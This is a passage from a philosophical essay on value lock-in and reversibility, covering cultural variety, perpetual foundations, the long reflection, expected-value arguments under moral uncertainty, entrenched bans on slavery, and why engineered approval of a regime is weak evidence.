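Bostrom and Hanson could both be right. Selection may be too weak to keep present societies going, and may become far too strong if minds can copy themselves. But a singleton that addressed Bostrom's concern could worsen Hanson's, because it might leave the world with only one culture and nothing to replace it if it went wrong.

Suppose each culture has an independent 30 per cent chance of developing a fatal flaw. If there is only one culture, the chance of losing everything is 30 per cent. If there are ten, the chance that all of them fail is about 6 in a million, but the chance that at least one fails rises to 97 per cent. Variety makes humanity as a whole safer, but does some harm to people born into the cultures that fail. Letting them leave reduces that harm, but it also makes the cultures more alike, which is part of what Hanson fears.

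Some of Hanson's own remedies could lead to entrenchment. One is to let charitable foundations reinvest their money for ever, which he says British law stopped for fear of the "dead hand of the past". He thinks such foundations would give capitalism an interest in the distant future. But if a foundation owned 0.1 per cent of the world's wealth, and its fund grew by 5 per cent a year while the world's wealth grew by 2 per cent, it would own about 1.8 per cent after a century and about a third after two. Hanson expects returns to fall as foundations grow, which would slow this down. Even so, people who died centuries ago would have a lot of influence over the living.

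### Does opposing lock-in favour persistence?

People who oppose lock-in often want a long period for humanity to think before it does anything irreversible. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord called this the long reflection. People would first make the world safe from catastrophes that could end or permanently cripple civilisation, and then work out what kind of future is worth having. *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), by the AI researcher Nate Soares, similarly recommends that whoever first gains great power from AI stabilise the world and then hand the big decisions to a process that allows moral growth. Soares asks us to imagine that the Romans had been able to make their morals permanent.

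A long reflection has to last, perhaps for centuries. During that time, somebody would have to stop impatient governments from claiming other star systems or making their own rule permanent. A critic could fairly say that people who want to keep the future open are therefore asking for a very stable regime themselves.

Supporters of a long reflection want the regime to be stable until it has done its work, for the sake of what it makes possible. Soares says that a short reflection would be better than a long one if it were enough. If the reflection turned into a priesthood that punished dissent, its supporters would have strong reason to bring it down, whereas someone who valued its persistence for its own sake would have a reason to keep it.

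A commenter on Soares's post raises a harder objection, that there is no neutral procedure for letting values develop. Somebody has to decide who takes part, whether children vote, what kinds of persuasion to allow and when the discussion is over. Each choice makes some conclusions more likely than others. Soares hopes that a well-designed process would reach much the same result whoever set it up, but the commenter expects that different starting points could lead to different results.

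The commenter is probably right that no procedure is neutral, but some procedures can still be better than others. A council of generals and an assembly of all adults are both biased, but the assembly hears from more of the people its decisions will affect. If it can also change its own rules, later members can correct some of its founders' biases. Supporters of a long reflection therefore have to defend it by appealing to values such as fairness and openness to argument, and can't present it as value-free.

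### Moral uncertainty as a reason for reversibility

The usual reason for keeping decisions reversible is that we may be wrong. People who were confident that slavery was natural, or that heretics deserved burning, were often as intelligent as we are. If we have made similar mistakes, the harm would keep accumulating for as long as our decisions were locked in.

Suppose a government is 70 per cent sure of its values. A century under those values is worth 100 if they are right and −100 if they are wrong, so locking them in now has an expected value of

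0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40

per century. If a century of reflection would raise the chance of choosing correctly to 90 per cent, the expected value afterwards would be 80 per century. Over a million years, the cost of waiting for one century is trivial.

But waiting has risks. Let r be the chance that fanatics seize power during the reflection and lock in values worth −100 a century. The expected value of waiting is then

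80(1 − r) − 100r = 80 − 180r,

which is less than 40 if r is more than about 22 per cent. A government that expects fanatics to win may therefore have a reason, by this calculation, to lock in its own values first. MacAskill observes in the Forethought essay that it can seem "morally reckless" not to, since a fascist regime might take over one day.

He adds that a fascist could reason in the same way about communism or liberal democracy. Each side would feel entitled to act first, and the quickest or most ruthless would win the resulting race. People with very different values therefore share a reason to agree that nobody will lock anything in, provided they can check that the others comply. This also suggests that governments should distrust their own estimates of r, because rulers who want to stay in power easily believe that their opponents are fanatics.

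Moral uncertainty supports reversibility only if reflection is likely to improve our views. We can't establish this just by saying that present morality is better than past morality. A monk from 1400 would see decline in our society, and each generation tends to see the past as a slow approach to its own opinions. A process that brings in evidence and lets victims speak deserves more confidence than one that merely takes a long time. Opinions about witches changed partly because people learned more about what causes disease and bad weather, and opinions about slavery changed partly because formerly enslaved people such as Olaudah Equiano and Frederick Douglass could publish what had happened to them.

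Another reason for reversibility, besides uncertainty, is that later generations have a claim to govern themselves. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, which he took to be about the length of a generation. His point would hold even for people who were certain that their constitution was perfect. Madison replied that governments would become too changeable, and that later generations benefit from what earlier ones build and can fairly inherit some of the costs. Both were partly right. A constitution that people can amend, but not on a whim, respects the claims of the living without expiring every 19 years.

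### Entrenching a ban on slavery

Someone who values reversibility can still support making the ban on slavery hard to repeal. Slavery takes away people's power to object, so a mistaken repeal would be harder to correct, because the people best placed to point out the mistake would be enslaved. An entrenched ban leaves everyone free to argue against it, so if it somehow turned out to be wrong, people could still discover this and campaign for a change.

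Mistakenly repealing the ban could also ruin millions of lives, which is far worse than mistakenly keeping it and depriving some people of whatever benefit slavery was supposed to bring. And we are about as sure that slavery is wrong as we are of anything in ethics. These reasons support making the ban very hard to remove, and none of them depends on persistence being valuable.

The same legal device can entrench slavery. In March 1861 the United States Congress approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred any future amendment that let Congress interfere with slavery in the states where it existed. A few states ratified it before the Civil War made it irrelevant. The amendment was a disgrace even though it would have made the constitution more stable.

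Even a ban that deserves entrenchment can contain errors. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in the United States in 1865, except as a punishment for crime. Southern states then hired out prisoners, most of them black, to plantations and mines, where many died. For centuries many Christians and Muslims held that they should not enslave members of their own faith but could enslave other people. If they had made that rule permanent, it would never have protected anyone else. It is therefore better to make a protection hard to weaken but easy to extend.

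Entrenchment of this kind is much weaker than lock-in. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids amendments that affect the principle of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy, but it also allows the German people to freely adopt a new constitution. Making the protection permanent would require an enforcer that nobody could ever overrule. MacAskill warns that committing the world to a few minimal norms might lead to a much fuller lock-in. An enforcer strong enough to guarantee that nobody ever owns slaves might also have permanent control over what counts as slavery. A somewhat less secure ban, upheld by many courts and countries, is probably safer.

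### What the subjects' approval is worth

The rulers of the million-year tyranny could answer their critics by holding a vote, which they would probably win if they could choose their subjects' preferences. Suppose that after half a million years, 99 per cent of the subjects sincerely say they approve of the regime.

Approval is evidence that a regime is good only if people would be less likely to approve of a bad one. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is right in a room at 20 degrees, but it would show the same reading in a freezer. If the rulers designed their subjects to approve of whatever happened, 99 per cent would approve whether the regime was good or terrible. Their vote would therefore not be evidence that the regime was good, even if it were repeated every year for a million years.

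Milder versions of this happen without any new technology. In 1944, the year after the worst of the Bengal famine, a survey near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. The economist Amartya Sen reports that 48.5 per cent of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows, although he thought the widows were more deprived. Women who had learned to expect little for themselves may have seen little to complain about.

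The rulers might object that everyone is taught their values. People in democracies mostly approve of democracy, and their schools taught them to. That weakens their approval as evidence, but not to the same degree. Their teachers can't determine what they will believe, they hear from people who disagree, and some of them change their minds. When people could have come to reject a regime and still support it, their support is some evidence about the regime.

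Apart from its value as evidence, approval can also matter because a contented subject may suffer less than a frightened one. If life in the tyranny were pleasant, its value per century might not be −50. Some philosophers would then have no objection to the tyranny, while others would say that the rulers still wrong their subjects by making them unable to want anything else. Asking the subjects would not settle the disagreement, because they will say what their designers intended them to say.

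The same caution applies to values that deserve to last. If we could design our descendants to detest slavery, nearly all of them would approve of banning it, but their approval would not be evidence that the ban was right. To judge that, they would need to know what slavery did to people, so those who want the ban to last should preserve the testimony of people like Equiano and Douglass as well as the law.
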